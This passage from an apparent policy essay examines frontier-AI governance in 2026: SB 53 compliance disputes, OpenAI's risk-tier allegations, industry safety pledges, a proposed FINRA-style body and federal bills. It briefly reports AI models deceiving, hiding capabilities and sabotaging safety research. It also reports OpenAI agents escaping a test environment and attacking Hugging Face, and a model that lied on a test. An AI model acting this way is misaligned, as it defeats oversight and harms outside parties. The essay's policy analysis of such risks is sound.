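Anthropic's conduct fits this concern. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

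One reasonable defence of keeping two documents is that a company can use a voluntary policy to try out ideas and a legal one to record what it is sure it can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains ambitious goals that the company might not meet, and it might delete them if missing one could be illegal. But the public then shouldn't treat the stricter, voluntary policy as evidence of what the law requires of Anthropic.

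#### Which laws set a minimum

All these laws set some minimum procedures. California requires a company to report serious incidents even if its own framework doesn't mention reporting, and from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to be audited even if their frameworks don't mention audits. These duties help outsiders learn what happened, but they don't require a model to be safe.

The European rules set the most substantive requirements. The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory can't omit a risk on the grounds that its model would do badly. But each company largely defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. None of these laws contains a numerical limit on risk like those in aviation or nuclear power.

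Some people think it is wise not to set a standard yet. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who argues that SB 53's open-endedness is arguably a strength, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. That is a good argument against writing detailed test procedures into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring companies to meet a standard that somebody else has set. American companies' auditors, for example, apply accounting rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent non-profit that a federal regulator oversees.

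### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but was "activating the associated safeguards".

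The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released a model without activating all the safeguards its own safety framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that these included special safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk. They are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these misalignment safeguards in place before the release. If it broke its framework, it probably broke California's AI safety law as well.

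OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, whose wording it called "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the system card that it intended to require the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk came with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. It had concluded from its tests and its internal experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

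OpenAI's critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous, and neither did the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked long-range autonomy. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the top scores on benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxy measures.

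OpenAI may have intended this reading all along. But it published the clarification with the model that needed it, when it could have clarified the wording in advance. A company that can settle doubts about its rules this way is bound only by its latest interpretation. Under SB 53, a court could now decide what the words meant, whereas no outsider could force such a ruling on Anthropic in the dispute over the word "public".

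So far no court has done so. At the time, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. It has since opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and subpoenaed the company, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). But that investigation and the November lawsuit concern the attack on Hugging Face, and the lawsuit's title page cites the laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53.

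#### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, which is easier to check. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses for its legal duties. In it, OpenAI said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of the four risks named in the European code. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had since made three major releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them.

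OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. This was the category people most wanted to see, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment that summer.

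OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, and whether that would be enough depends on what it promised to publish. Still, this allegation shows that specific rules are easier to check. Anyone can look in a system card for a tier from one to three, whereas the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the meaning of a phrase and on an ability that nobody can measure well.

A numerical rule can be just as easy to check. In August 2025 xAI said it wouldn't release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the state could not have enforced the limit.

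### Pledges without legal force

#### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the accord that Trump called "morally binding". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* sets out the four layers of control that each company agreed to adopt:

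1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to make sure those controls work and to fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the teams and auditors and receive their reports.

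This is a sensible way to find failures like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. An internal team assigned to check every control might have asked much earlier whether the filters covered the contractors' platforms. But the auditor examines whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. The accord therefore deals much more with compliance than with how strong the controls must be.

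In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball notes that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law on deceptive business practices. But within days, according to Duball, there were reports that the commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

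The accord may have some legal effect. If a company tells the public that it has all four layers when it has only two, a state could try to sue it for deception, as California has done over OpenAI's statements about testing. A company that openly withdrew from the accord would be much harder to sue.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. The main argument for such an accord is speed. The companies agreed on it within weeks of a serious incident, when Congress had agreed on nothing, and they can revise it as they learn which controls work.

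Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution takes the opposite view in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stressing the need to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. The accord's design partly supports this criticism. Each company's board oversees the controls, but directors mainly answer to the company and its owners. An independent director can ask whether a safeguard works but may have no mandate to decide how much risk people outside the company should bear.

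Cato's case for the accord is strongest if the accord is a first step, as Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it. If the accord takes the place of a law, Brookings has the better argument, because the public would still have no say in how strong the controls should be.

#### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed a broader declaration in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations. The declaration stayed open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, bringing the total to nine countries, but listed only nine companies. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta,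 the United States or China.

The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have a way to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. If the shutdown method works, it could help with agents that escape before release. The developers also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but only in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already refuses to admit evaluators could argue that this promise doesn't require it to change.

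The signatories also committed to complying strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this adds depends on the country, since the European Union has binding duties while the United States has no federal safety standard for frontier models. The signatories also committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and building early warning systems. They recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, but the declaration sets no deadlines or penalties.

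LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. A company risks little by signing a third pledge in about ten weeks if nobody checks whether it kept the first two.

### An industry body under government supervision

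Under a middle course, the industry would write common rules and the government would approve and enforce them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the proposal led to talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before release.

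FINRA is a private organisation, but firms that trade shares for the public have to join it. It has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or ban them from the business for life. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry and has the final say over FINRA's rules. Small rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes first need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months.

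Thomas, a Harvard law student writing for Lawfare, proposes the same arrangement for AI. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above a certain size to join an industry body, probably the Frontier Model Forum. If a member's model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the company would have to do further tests before releasing it. If the company released the model without doing them, the body could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could step in if the body did nothing.

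This would fix two weaknesses of SB 53. A company couldn't reduce its duties by promising less, because it would share one set of rules with its rivals. A public agency would approve those rules, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. It would also address much of Anthropic's case for industry-wide restraint, since no member would lose business by being the only one to keep a safeguard. But it would not bind Chinese companies that stayed out of the American market.

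#### The antitrust problem

Without a law of this kind, competitors that agree to hold back risk breaking American competition law. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe, 2021) explains that agreements between rivals not to make certain products are normally illegal, however good the reasons for them. In 1978 engineers told the Supreme Court that they had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this sort of argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American competition law.

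O'Keefe suggests one possible way around this. Courts have treated some professional standards more leniently, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A standard can qualify only if a professional body issues it, it doesn't directly affect prices or output, and it corrects a market failure such as customers' inability to judge quality. An association of AI engineers might therefore be able to forbid its members to build unsafe AI. O'Keefe claims only that this argument is plausible.

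Under this argument, the benefit has to go to customers, who can't easily tell whether a model is safe. The danger to everyone else doesn't count, even though it is the main reason for wanting such an agreement. A statute is a much more secure basis for coordination. Thomas points out that FINRA can coordinate standards among rival firms without breaking competition law because Congress wrote the system into statute.

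#### Rules that protect the companies writing them

An industry body might also write rules that suit its members. In the 1990s, American share dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide at their customers' expense. The scandal led the SEC to require such bodies to have more varied governing boards, including seats for the public.

Thomas thinks established companies are less likely to shut out newcomers in AI than in stockbroking, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars and following safety rules would add little by comparison. This argument is fair for a rival that trains a similar model and sells access to it, but less convincing for a company like Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download. Larger rivals could require a safeguard that works only if the developer keeps control of the model. Such a rule might be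 justified, since downloaded models are harder to protect, but it would also remove a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell which purpose mattered more.

The members could also agree on rules that are too weak. There would be perhaps a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, so a few companies would have great influence. Thomas proposes to address this with independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. The agency's willingness is hard to guarantee by statute, because a later government could appoint people who seldom intervene.

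Testing alone would not be enough. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty on companies to fix the problems evaluators find. The body the three companies are discussing would need the power to delay a release, but no voluntary body can impose a delay on a company that is free to leave.

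### What lobbying shows

Companies that want credit for self-regulation often say they would also welcome a law. Their lobbying is some evidence of whether they mean it, because a binding law would remove their freedom to change their minds. This evidence is most informative when the law would require a company to do something it doesn't already do.

By this test, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is modest evidence of sincerity. Anthropic already published a framework, so the law added little work, but it exposed the company to penalties. The thin document Anthropic later wrote to comply with the law reduced that exposure.

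OpenAI asked California for more regulation in August 2026, weeks after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company may have learned from the incident, or it may have wanted to repair its reputation and influence rules that were likely to come anyway. In September it backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators in AI companies. This is better evidence that it had learned from the incident, because the evaluators would see records that OpenAI now keeps private. But the attorney general's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. A company can have good legal reasons to resist a broad subpoena, but if the accusation is accurate, OpenAI was asking for more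 oversight in general while resisting it in its own case.

Trade associations make a company's lobbying harder to judge, because a company can praise a bill in public while paying fees to a group that fights it. In 2025 an analysis for the California State Assembly listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents of SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Opposing a bill doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may honestly think the bill would do more harm than good.

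#### Where the federal bills stand

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. In March the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Duball reports that in September Trump still opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles that a House task force had drawn up.

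Members of Congress have since put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards |
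| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and developers would be liable when their models harm others through unintended actions |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the approval that Ayres and Braithwaite thought essential, although officials would approve the model as well as the company's rules. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they want in some form. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would rely mainly on their own rules and the state laws until mid-2028.
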